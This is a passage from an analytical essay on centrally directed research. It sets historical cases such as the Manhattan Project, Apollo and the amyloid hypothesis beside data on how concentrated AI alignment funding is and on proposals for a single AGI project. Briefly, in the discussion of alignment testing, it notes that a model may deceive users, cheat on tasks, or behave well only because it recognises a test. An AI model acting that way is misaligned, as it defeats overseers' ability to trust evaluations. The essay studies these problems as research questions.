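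*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) provides a more direct test by comparing how much the terms used in different papers varied across whole fields before and after language models became widespread. Topics in physics and mathematics stayed about as diverse after 2022 as before. Health and life sciences seemed to narrow sharply, but most of the decline disappeared when 105 stock phrases were removed, so the papers had become more alike in format rather than in subject. Computer science did converge around deep learning and generative AI, but researchers in that field study the new models as well as use them.

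## Case histories of centrally directed research

Citation databases can show that centralized fields differ from others, but not how leaders choose an approach or what changes their minds. Historians can trace those decisions through memos. Four questions help compare the cases: who set the direction, what happened to rival approaches, how bad news reached the people in charge, and how long they took to change course. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme both reached their goals, while the Human Brain Project and Alzheimer's research led to bitter disputes.

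### The Manhattan Project's parallel methods

An atomic bomb needs a material that can sustain a chain reaction. In 1942 the American project had two candidates, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72 percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium had to come from nuclear reactors, which nobody had yet built. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, counts seven methods of separating uranium that scientists had identified by 1941.

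General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who directed the Manhattan Project, set its course with a few scientific administrators. In October 1942 he asked the physicists how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected them to say within 25 or 50 percent, but they said within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

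The leaders knew too little to choose one method, so they backed several at once. James Conant, one of the administrators, warned in the spring of 1942 that if they discarded some methods early they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". On May 23, a committee reviewed four routes to a bomb, three for uranium and one for plutonium. According to the Nuclear Museum, the committee recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible because it couldn't identify a front-runner. Groves later said that if one method was good and another promising, they should build both, since time mattered more than money.

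The leaders did drop methods that failed. The centrifuge could separate uranium, but it used huge amounts of energy and soon broke down, and the army stopped supporting it in January 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum. The leaders had also passed over thermal diffusion, which uses heat to separate uranium. Philip Abelson was developing it for the Navy, but according to *More Uranium Research*, a history of the project's early work, he lost all contact with the project's leadership in 1942.

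By the spring of 1944, both remaining separation methods were behind schedule. In June, Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested using Abelson's process to enrich uranium slightly before feeding it into the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. By April 1945, the project had confirmed that the best sequence was thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation.

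Lenfle argues that earlier writers on the atomic bomb project missed that its uranium separation methods ended up as stages of a single process, with one of them added late. In the 1950s, economists at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, had used the project as their model of how to run several approaches side by side and then pick the best. They thought the benefit of adding approaches fell quickly after the third or fourth. Because approaches can sometimes be combined, alternatives can be worth more than the allocation models suggest, since in those models the team on the wrong approach contributes nothing.

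### From the plutonium gun to implosion

At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer gave priority to the gun design for the bomb because it built on long experience with artillery. In this design, an explosive charge fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. He assigned a small group to work on implosion as a backup, in which explosives surrounding a plutonium core crush it inwards.

According to the US Department of Energy's history of the project, Deke Parsons, who was in charge of both designs, gave implosion, the backup, a low priority. Seth Neddermeyer ran the early tests in relative obscurity and struggled to make the explosions symmetrical. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann visited and argued that a much faster implosion would be more symmetrical and need less plutonium. This excited Oppenheimer, who put the chemist George Kistiakowsky on the problem. Here an eminent visitor's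 prestige helped a minority approach get a proper hearing.

Plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. If they do so too often, the chain reaction in a gun-type bomb starts before the two pieces of plutonium have come together, and the bomb fizzles. The first samples, made in a cyclotron, had seemed acceptable. In April 1944 Los Alamos received plutonium from a prototype reactor at Oak Ridge, and its rate of spontaneous fission was five times as high. The physicists repeated the measurements until July with the same result, and on July 17 the project gave up the plutonium gun. Oppenheimer reorganized the whole laboratory around implosion within two weeks, and the first implosion bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945.

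The leaders took about three months to abandon their preferred design and another year to make the alternative work. The choice was made easier by a measurement that nobody could dispute and by the very large investment that the switch protected. Without implosion, the plutonium plants would have been useless to the war effort. Oppenheimer had to admit that a method was wrong, but not that the project had been wrong to make plutonium.

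A small backup team is worth much more if the director is prepared to enlarge it when the main approach fails. In the earlier example of 100 researchers, a team of five on the second approach added little to the chance of success, but that team never grew. The implosion group maintained a body of experience for more than a year, and then the director moved most of the laboratory onto its approach.

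### Houbolt and the route to the Moon

When President Kennedy committed the United States in May 1961 to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, NASA had not decided how to do it. The favourite was direct ascent, in which one enormous rocket, Nova, would send a spacecraft to land on the Moon and fly home. In Earth-orbit rendezvous, two smaller rockets would launch parts of the spacecraft, which would join up near Earth before going on to land on the Moon. In lunar-orbit rendezvous, most of the spacecraft would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down to the surface and returned to it.

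John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia, became the main advocate of the lunar-orbit method. He calculated that it would cut the weight launched from Earth by a factor of 2 to 2.5, and presented this to NASA's leaders on December 14, 1960. According to *Enchanted Rendezvous* (Hansen, 1995), Max Faget, an engineer in the Space Task Group, which ran the astronaut programme, stood up and said, "His figures lie."

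Faget's objection had some substance. A separate lander needed its own cabin, guidance and power supply, and Houbolt's critics thought he had underestimated their weight. Nobody had yet joined two spacecraft in orbit anywhere, and if the attempt failed near the Moon, the astronauts would die there. Houbolt's complaint was that people wouldn't study the question. NASA went through five committees in 1961:

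| Committee | When it worked | What it did with lunar-orbit rendezvous |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Early 1961 | Sent one member to ask about it, then recommended direct ascent |
| Fleming | May 1961 | Avoided the subject of rendezvous and studied the Nova rocket |
| Lundin | June 1961 | Ranked it a distant third, with no first-place votes |
| Heaton | June to August 1961 | Refused to discuss it because its instructions covered only Earth orbit |
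| Golovin | July to October 1961 | Compared it with the other methods and recommended a mixture of two |

Senior officials could narrow a committee's options before it began. Abe Silverstein, who directed NASA's space flight programmes, told the Lundin Committee's members that "we're not going to the Moon using any of those schemes", by which he meant any kind of rendezvous, but they looked at rendezvous anyway. Houbolt was a full member of the Heaton Committee, but its chairman told him to write his own minority report.

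On November 15, 1961, Houbolt sent a nine-page letter to Robert Seamans, NASA's second-ranking official, bypassing all his superiors. He feared he would lose his job for it. He was angry mainly about the ground rules, which he thought had kept committees from considering what might be the best plan. Seamans took the letter seriously and passed it on. In January 1962 Joseph Shea, a newly hired systems engineer with no strong preference, went to Langley to hear the case for Houbolt's plan and found that the Space Task Group was beginning to favor it.

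When the group had tried to design the alternative, nobody could work out how to give astronauts the view of the ground they needed to land a spacecraft large enough to carry everything home. The engineers considered adding a porch and then a glass bubble. Faget later said that lunar-orbit rendezvous was the only sensible option left.

Wernher von Braun, whose centre in Alabama built the rockets, had the most to lose from Houbolt's method. Earth-orbit rendezvous would have required more of his rockets and perhaps a space station, and most of his staff wanted it. On June 7, 1962, he surprised them by recommending Houbolt's method. Hansen thinks the deadline was his main reason, since no work could proceed until NASA chose a route. NASA announced the decision on July 11, almost 19 months after Faget's outburst and eight months after Houbolt's letter.

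People still disagree about how much of this was Houbolt's doing. Robert Gilruth, who led the Space Task Group, maintained that NASA would have chosen the same method without Houbolt. Seamans disagreed, as did George Low, who had chaired the first committee and blamed himself for relying on one member's opinion. The idea itself would probably have survived without Houbolt, since a team at Vought had reached it independently and others had described it as early as 1916.

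Houbolt's freedom to keep working is easier to establish. Langley's management didn't support his plan, but the centre let its researchers follow their interests, and he had colleagues, time and a salary throughout. Although his opponents could keep his idea off an agenda, he could still do the calculations, and others could check them without building a rocket.

### The Human Brain Project

The European Commission launched the Human Brain Project in 2013. It was to cost about €1.2 billion over ten years and produce a computer simulation of the human brain. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) counted 113 partner organizations directed by Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne. He led a three-person executive committee that ran the project.

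The revolt against the Human Brain Project began in May 2014, when it became clear that its leaders meant to leave cognition research out of the next phase. According to Science|Business' *Europe’s €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says*, many neuroscientists thought this turned a biology project into a technology project. On July 7, 154 of them published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which said the project had been controversial and divisive from the beginning. The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 800 according to Scientific American, threatened to boycott the project.

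Neither Markram nor the Commission gave way at first. According to Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan*, Markram described the criticism as a minority view among the project's partners. Later that month, Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014) reported that the Commission defended the project's right to choose its own research but promised to look at its management.

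A mediation committee of 27 scientists then reviewed both sides' arguments, and all but two members agreed with the critics on almost every point. Their report, published in March 2015, criticized the concentration of power in a few leading scientists, especially Markram, and urged the project to break its simulation into smaller parts (Bio-IT World, *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project*, 2015). It also found that money was running short. Research Professional News lists reduced European funding, widening scientific goals and national agencies' reluctance to join as factors.

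The project's board had already voted on February 26 to disband the executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015), and a governing board of 22 members took over. The vote came about nine months after the decision that provoked the revolt. Peter Dayan, a neuroscientist who had served on the mediation committee, said in Science|Business' *€1B Human Brain Project back on track after Commission signs new contract* that the project had adopted a substantial fraction of the governance proposals, but that only a "comparatively minor-to-modest fraction" of the scientific ones had led to meaningful change.

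The outcome is hard to call a victory for either side. The project ended in 2023 without the simulation it had promised, but an expert panel appointed to assess it found that it had made significant contributions to brain research and praised EBRAINS, the shared digital infrastructure it left behind. Helmholtz's *Successful Pioneering Work* (2024), which reports these findings, reproduces the announcement of a research centre that took part in the project, so it probably emphasizes the favourable parts.

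Most of the critics had jobs and grants elsewhere, so unlike staff in a directed project, they could refuse the project's money and say so in public. Even then, they found it easier to remove the leaders than to redirect the work, perhaps because the budget, hiring and software already reflected the original plan.

### The amyloid hypothesis

Critics of Alzheimer's research describe much the same kind of control, although nobody directed the field. People with Alzheimer's disease have clumps of a protein called amyloid between their brain cells and tangles of another protein, tau, inside them. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins argued in *Science* that amyloid causes the tangles, cell death and dementia. This amyloid hypothesis guided most attempts to find a drug over the next 25 years.

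Several drugs that targeted amyloid did not help patients in large trials, and at least one made them worse. Many old people also had plenty of amyloid but no dementia. In 2019 Sharon Begley, a journalist at the medical news site STAT, reported on more than two dozen interviews with scientists who had pursued other explanations, such as infection or inflammation. They told her that believers in the amyloid hypothesis had kept them from getting grants, publications and jobs. If they were right, this was gatekeeping. But people whose proposals are rejected have reason to blame the reviewers, and interviews can't show how good the rejected work was.

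Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis answer that the genetic evidence justified their persistence. Rare mutations that change how the body makes amyloid cause Alzheimer's disease in middle age. People with Down's syndrome carry an extra copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid is made from, and most develop the disease's brain changes by about 40. A variant found in Iceland that reduces amyloid production protects against dementia. Supporters also say that the early trials were poor tests, because some drugs removed little amyloid and some patients had none to remove, as brain scans later showed.

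Trials of two antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain strengthened this reply. In the main trial of lecanemab, which van Dyck and colleagues published in 2023, 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's took the drug or a placebo for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of impairment, those on the placebo worsened by 1.66 points and those on the drug by 1.21, which is 27 percent less. The difference of 0.45 points equals about five months of decline at the placebo group's rate. A trial of donanemab, published the same year by Sims and colleagues, found that the drug slowed decline on the same scale by 29 percent. Brain scans showed swelling in 13 percent of patients on lecanemab and 24 percent of those on donanemab, compared with about 2 percent on placebos. Most patients with swelling had no symptoms, but a few patients died.

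Critics reply that a difference of half a point is too small for most patients or their families to notice. They also point to aducanumab, an earlier antibody, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2021 against the advice of its expert panel. The agency reasoned that a drug that removed amyloid was likely to help patients, although only one of the two main trials found a benefit. The maker withdrew the drug in 2024. That year *Nature* also retracted a much-cited 2006 paper on one form of amyloid because of manipulated images, although the case for the antibodies had never depended on that paper.

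The trials make it hard to argue that the field spent decades on an entirely false idea, but they don't show that it divided its effort well. Amyloid can contribute to the disease and still have received too large a share of the money, and a treatment that slows decline by about a quarter leaves most of the decline unexplained. By the early 2020s, about thirty years after Hardy and Higgins wrote, most of the drugs in trials for Alzheimer's targeted something other than amyloid.

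Companies announced their failed trials in this case, but each trial took years. Each failure also had a plausible excuse, and some of these excuses proved correct. For most of that time, an outsider couldn't have known whether persistence was justified or a sign of entrenchment.

### Lysenko

The Soviet state suppressed genetics by force. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, rejected the subject and claimed that farmers could change the heredity of crops by changing the conditions in which they grew. He won Stalin's support by promising better harvests. In 1940 the police arrested his best-known opponent, the plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Universities then stopped teaching genetics, and officials dismissed large numbers of biologists.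 Each year's harvest could have exposed his errors, but he relied on favourable reports from farms instead of controlled trials, and contradicting him was dangerous. He kept his main post until 1965, a few months after his last patron, Nikita Khrushchev, fell from power. Soviet biologists were able to recover the subject because geneticists in other countries had continued to work on it.

### What helped the successful projects

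The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a goal that their leaders couldn't reinterpret, because it would be clear whether the bomb exploded and whether the astronauts came home. The Human Brain Project's leaders and critics disagreed about what the project was for, so no result could have settled their dispute.

| Case | How long it took to learn that an approach was failing | Who kept alternatives going | How long the leaders took to change course |
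|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Months | The project itself | 3 months |
| Apollo | Months, from design studies | Another NASA centre | 19 months |
| Human Brain Project | Years, and people disagreed about the test | Scientists with other funding | 9 months for the management, longer for the science |
| Amyloid hypothesis | Years for each trial | A minority with difficulty getting grants | Decades, with no single leader to decide |

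Feedback came quickly because it came from physics or engineering. Oppenheimer had a measurement from a plutonium sample, and Faget had a spacecraft whose pilots couldn't see out. Both projects also had a funded alternative that was far enough along to take over, and leaders who accepted the result, although von Braun's staff would have preferred that he didn't. A leader gives way more readily when the evidence is clear and a replacement is ready, so some of what looks like open-mindedness in Oppenheimer and von Braun may have come from their circumstances.

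Two successes can't prove any of this. We know these projects in detail because they succeeded, and a directed project that dropped the right approach early may have left nobody to write its history. The same bias affects what we know about persistent dissenters. If one dissenter's campaign in ten is right, people will remember that one, but a leader at the time has to decide how much attention to give all ten. The Lundin Committee also considered a plan to land fuel and equipment on the Moon first and have the astronauts assemble their return craft there. Houbolt called it "the most harebrained idea" he had ever heard, but it scored only slightly below his own plan, and one committee member ranked it first.

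Alignment research meets the first two conditions only in part. Researchers can quickly measure whether a current model deceives its users or cheats on a task, but they want to know how a more capable model will behave. Los Alamos faced a similar problem when the cyclotron samples gave a misleadingly good result. The prototype reactor revealed the error because it made plutonium in much the same way as the full-scale plants would. Developers can similarly test a method on models of intermediate capability, provided that the problem appears in those models. However, a model may behave well because it has recognized a test, a difficulty that did not arise in measuring plutonium's fission rate.

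The Manhattan Project could also test its finished bomb in a remote desert. A full-scale test of a very capable AI system could cause the harm it was meant to rule out, so research leaders might have to choose between approaches on weaker evidence than Groves or von Braun had.

Several funded groups now pursue different approaches to alignment. A single project could keep these alternatives going internally, as Groves did, or leave them to outsiders who might lack the computing power to test them. Houbolt needed little more than a slide rule and a few colleagues to show that another plan was better than the favoured one. An alignment researcher would often need access to the project's own models, and the leaders she wanted to persuade would decide whether she got it.

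## Data on who funds and steers AI alignment research

Many independent alignment groups depend on grants. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplies more than half of the counted grant money for AI safety. It mainly distributes the wealth of Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. AI companies also employ alignment researchers but don't publish what they spend on them. Most available figures cover AI safety as a whole, which includes security, policy and training as well as alignment.

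### Who pays

Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about as much as it gave to all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new organization for mathematical and experimental alignment research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. By comparison, the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divided £27 million (about $36 million) among 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *Funding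 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Governments, companies and foundations contributed to that fund, and OpenAI gave £5.6 million.

The broadest comparison comes from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) by Manifund, a small funder that posts grant proposals publicly. The bulletin combines public grant lists with job advertisements, private communications and guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (mostly forecasts) | What the figures count | Source |
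|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | For 2025, a grant list on AI and one on catastrophic risks in general | Manifund |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Donors' money that it directs | Manifund |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Grants for all causes, mostly AI | Manifund |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | For 2026, the most it plans to give to all its causes | Manifund |
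| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Estimates, because the fund publishes no yearly totals | Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | AI safety grants to researchers | Manifund |
| Astralis Foundation | Not published | $100M | Money it plans to raise and pass on | Manifund |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity and cybersecurity | Manifund |
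| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | The first round of a new pooled fund | Manifund |
| Four smaller funders | $7M | $33M | Mostly grants to individuals and new projects | Manifund |
| Alignment Project | None | £27M | Alignment research only, awarded in February 2026 | UK AISI |
| AI companies' own research | Not published | Not published | | |

The two totals for Coefficient Giving in 2025 differ because they cover different categories and because its public lists are incomplete. Manifund notes that the lists omit the Resolution grant. The forecasts are even less reliable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 86 percent of the fund's 2025 money went to AI, so its total is a fair guide to its AI spending, but Macroscopic also funds animal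 welfare and doesn't publish a breakdown.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, could eventually give more than all the others. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), that the foundation had made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and AI resilience. By June 2026 the foundation was finalizing about $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of them, so outsiders can't tell how much will go to alignment.

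### How concentrated the money is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of everyone's shares. If three funders supply 60, 30 and 10 percent of the money, the index is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. It would be 0.33 with three equal funders and 1 with a single funder. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would be just as concentrated, in this case about 2.2. The same formula gives the number of independent opinions in a star network.

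The grant totals for 2025 are roughly comparable, since they all cover money that outside funders gave or directed in one year. Eight funders have a total above zero. Coefficient Giving's share is 72 percent, and the index is 0.54, which corresponds to fewer than two funders of equal size. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million instead of Manifund's lowers the index to 0.50.

In the forecasts for 2026, Coefficient Giving's share falls to 54 percent and the index falls to 0.33, the value for three funders of equal size. The true fall is probably smaller, partly because Astralis began giving before 2026 but has no figure for 2025. These calculations leave out the Alignment Project because several of its backers are already on the list.

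Some funders also share donors. Moskovitz is funding $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Adding both amounts to Coefficient Giving's total raises the 2026 index only from 0.33 to 0.35, because Coefficient Giving is already much larger than the other funders.

Company spending could change the answer completely. The columnist Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Even a few hundred people can be expensive if they earn AI company salaries and use a lot of computing power. If three companies each spent $300 million on safety research in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share would drop to 28 percent and the index to 0.21. If one company spent $2 billion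 and the others nothing, that company's share would be 78 percent and the index 0.63. These amounts are invented, and nobody can say which scenario is closer to the truth until the companies publish their real spending.

Publication data are a poor substitute for budget data. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to classify companies' research as safety or other topics based on titles. Its author warns against using this measure to compare Google DeepMind with OpenAI or Anthropic, because adding a paper to an index isn't the same as putting a post on the front page of a company's website. Titles also don't show how many people or computers the work required.

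### Calls for proposals, training and jobs

A funder can steer research before it rejects any proposals. UK AISI's Challenge Fund asks for research within the institute's remit and particularly welcomes proposals in its priority areas. In another of its programmes, *The Alignment Project*, shortlisted applicants spent four weeks revising their proposals with a "Research Sponsor", according to the programme's guidance. Winners were to receive funding monthly, after reporting on agreed milestones. The sponsors' help probably improved the proposals, but it also gave the institute a chance to pull them towards its own view of the problem. The list of winning projects doesn't show how far the proposals moved towards that view.

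Funding calls can be broad, though. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas, according to Longterm Wiki, an automated reference site. A researcher with an idea outside those areas might still decide not to apply, and nobody else would know.

The same funding also affects who enters the field. In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave about $1 million to the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a course that prepares engineers for technical alignment jobs, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. It also gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers and, since September 2026, has run Coefficient Giving's former grant programme for people changing careers. A course can spread an approach even if nobody intends it to, because students learn their teachers' methods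 and may know few others when they choose their first project.

Fellowships do this more directly, since fellows usually work with an established researcher. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* says that MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, takes more than 100 people a year and that 78 percent of its alumni work on alignment. It also says that more than 40 percent of Anthropic's fellows got full-time jobs, presumably at Anthropic. The site is machine-made, so these figures are only a rough guide. If they are right, a few dozen mentors strongly influence what the next generation works on, and a company can observe fellows for months before deciding whom to hire.

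Outside groups also struggle to compete for experienced people. Resolution pays well above typical nonprofit and university salaries, but says it can't match the shares that leading AI companies offer. A researcher who joins a company may keep working on the same approach, but the company can reassign her, whereas a grant would usually have tied her to the project she proposed.

### Access to models and computing power

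In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces its grant to the Alignment Project, OpenAI argues that AI companies are uniquely placed to do research that requires frontier models and a lot of computing power. It thinks independent teams are most valuable for conceptual, theoretical and exploratory work, particularly work whose errors are unrelated to the companies' own. That research might still be useful if today's dominant methods stop working on more capable systems.

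This is a good argument for paying outsiders to do theory, but it is less reassuring about approaches that need large experiments and don't interest any company. Alignment Project grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. The project also offers cloud computing and paid access to models, but this support is far too small to train a frontier model in a new way. Even Resolution, with $160 million, plans no large training runs. Outsiders can study finished models or experiment on small ones, but only a company can test whether a different training method works at full scale.

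More computing power is becoming available. Manifund lists a commitment by the chip maker NVIDIA to provide computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. It also lists AI Forge, a United States government programme that offers universities about $1.5 million per project for work on topics such as interpretability and control. Neither programme gives researchers a right to examine the internals of a company's latest model.

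The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restraint in AI development and is a small funder, asked seven researchers and governance experts to grade nine companies. The panel questioned the companies' dominant approaches, including interpretability and monitoring a model's written reasoning, because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. These methods may still be worth pursuing, since finding a problem could give developers a reason to stop a release. But if the companies have all underestimated how hard prevention is, competition among them won't correct the mistake.

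### Many funders or many approaches

A field can have concentrated funding and diverse research, or the reverse. If one funder divides its budget equally among five approaches, the Herfindahl index is 1 for funders and 0.2 for approaches. If five equal funders all back the same approach, the index is 0.2 for funders and 1 for approaches. The earlier models suggest that the second case is more dangerous when no one yet knows which approach will work, although in the first case several approaches can end at once if the funder changes its mind.

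Nobody publishes a reliable breakdown by approach. The closest figure is second-hand, from a post on the forum LessWrong that Longterm Wiki quotes. According to the post, 68 percent of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in technical safety grants in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what models can do or how they behave. That share alone would put the index for approaches at 0.46 or more. However, $28 million is a sixth of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving now reports for that year. Some of the difference went to security and training, and the rest may have gone to quite different research.

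Coefficient Giving's recent grants are more varied and, together with the Alignment Project's, suggest that the field is pursuing more than one idea. Besides Resolution, Coefficient Giving is supporting Redwood Research with more than $70 million over two years. Redwood specializes in AI control, while Resolution wants stronger reasons to believe that a model is aligned. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. The Alignment Project's winners include economists who study incentives, physicists who want to make training more predictable, and a team designing an AI system with as little agency as possible.

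The case for worrying about concentration rests more on who chooses what to fund. The founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences, and both organizations back the Alignment Project. The former head of AI safety at Schmidt Sciences now works at the OpenAI Foundation. The head of the Transformative AI Fund, one of the four smaller funders, also evaluates proposals for Lightcone Commons. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the research group FAR.AI received money from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now asks FAR.AI for its opinion of other people's proposals. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Redwood's chief executive as a member of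 the Alignment Project's advisory board. Resolution's founders include members of the UK AISI team that ran the Alignment Project.

In a small field, people with relevant experience often hold several such positions, and nothing suggests that any of these people acted improperly. But a researcher turned down by one funder may find the same people, or their friends, at the next. The 13 funders on Manifund's list therefore probably offer fewer than 13 independent chances of funding.

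Funders can also turn work down for reasons unrelated to its scientific promise. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the fund of that name, admitted in September 2026 that it had not forwarded to donors some applications that its own evaluators had recommended, because it doesn't want to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. The policy seems aimed more at advocacy than research, but it shows that one organization can still decide what reaches donors even when a fund has many evaluators.

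### The funders' reply

Coefficient Giving can reply that much of this research would not exist without it. Other sources of money have been unreliable. Manifund reports that the Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, which seems never to have materialized. An AI Safety Fund that the leading companies set up in 2023 with just over $10 million appears to be winding down. In February 2026 UK AISI promised a second round of the Alignment Project for the summer, but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. If Coefficient Giving had given less, the index would have looked better, but fewer approaches would have had any money.

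New funders have also arrived. Grants are forecast to grow by almost $1.3 billion between 2025 and 2026, with a little over half of the growth coming from organizations other than Coefficient Giving. Resolution expects a wave of donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. These donors could disagree with Coefficient Giving about which research matters but still share an interest in the success of an AI company. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees for this or a similar reason. Coefficient Giving says that when it invests in AI companies, it will normally donate the shares to a malaria charity so that it has no financial stake in the policies it supports.

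At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The organization approved Tsimerman's $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Such quick decisions could make it behave more like several funders with independent judgement, much as Kitcher thought independent laboratory heads would keep a field flexible. They also mean that two people who share a mistaken view can commit a large sum before anyone disagrees. Which happens more often depends on how much the grantmakers differ, and that isn't public.

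Small independent budgets have helped at least one unusual approach survive. In August 2023, four people with their own grant budgets at Manifund gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, which applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment. Timaeus later merged into Resolution. Manifund tells this story in *Regranting in 2026*, an appeal for more donations, where it would naturally choose its best example. Later funders may also have been impressed partly by the earlier grants, as the Matthew effect would predict. Still, the approach needed only one small group of supporters to get started, and it didn't have to convince the largest funder until it had results.

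### Missing records

Besides company budgets, the most important missing evidence is about the proposals that funders rejected. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and funded 60, or less than 7.5 percent. A public $1 million round on grantmaking.ai, a Manifund project, funded 33 of 581 applications, or 6 percent. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, funded eight of more than 100. These rates are low enough that funders could have shut out whole approaches without anyone noticing, but fair selection from many weak proposals could equally have produced them.

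Coefficient Giving's record would be hard to interpret even if it published every rejection, because it finds most of its grants through its own research, and people it never contacted don't count as rejected. It also says it will keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets, and that staff time is the main limit on its growth. *We're building grantmaking.ai* says the whole field is short of grantmakers and that small projects suffer most from the shortage. An approach can therefore go unfunded because no grantmaker had time to read about it.

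The records of successful grants have problems too. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of 4,900 grants, relies mostly on AI to label each one by cause and fills in guesses for funders that don't report. It is much better at showing who received money than which approach they used.

Funders could answer the main question at fairly low cost by labelling every proposal by approach and keeping the reviewers' scores. An outsider could then check whether proposals for unpopular approaches are rejected more often than proposals for popular ones with the same scores. With a few years of data, the outsider could also compare proposals just above and just below the funding cutoff, as Bol and colleagues did with Dutch grants, to see whether losing one grant ends a line of research or only delays it. Neither comparison would cover research inside companies, where a researcher may propose a project in conversation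 with a manager and a rejection may leave no record.

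## How a single AGI project could fix its alignment approach

An alignment researcher who fails to persuade one funder or company can still try another. A single AGI project would remove most of those alternatives. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, and the president of the European Commission has proposed a "CERN for AI". No government appears to have founded such a project yet, so the best evidence about who would choose its research direction is in the written proposals.

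### Who would choose the research direction

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the most restrictive proposal. One secure facility would have a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI, and member countries would ban everyone else from training models above a set amount of computing. The paper doesn't explain who would direct MAGIC's research, but it does settle part of the direction in advance. MAGIC would restrict the way companies now train large models and look for designs that are safe from the start. One example in the paper is cognitive emulation, which tries to build systems with predictable limits by imitating human reasoning. This was also the research programme of Conjecture, the company where Miotti worked. Cognitive emulation may be a good choice, but its inclusion shows that founders can write their preferred approach into a project before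 it has a chief scientist.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. As a fallback, they suggest fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, although these would be harder to secure and control.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of who would make the decisions. National representatives would appoint an executive director, who could overrule and dismiss the other directors. A director of research would select programmes with advice from an independent board, and the head of each programme would then have wide freedom over grants and partners. At least a quarter of staff spending and computing power would go to foundational work, such as interpretability and designs with mathematical guarantees. By its own standard, the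 institution would succeed even if only about one programme in ten met its goals, so its leaders could back ideas that were unlikely to work. However, the director of research would also appoint the expert panels that assess each programme, and an approach the director overlooked would never reach a panel.

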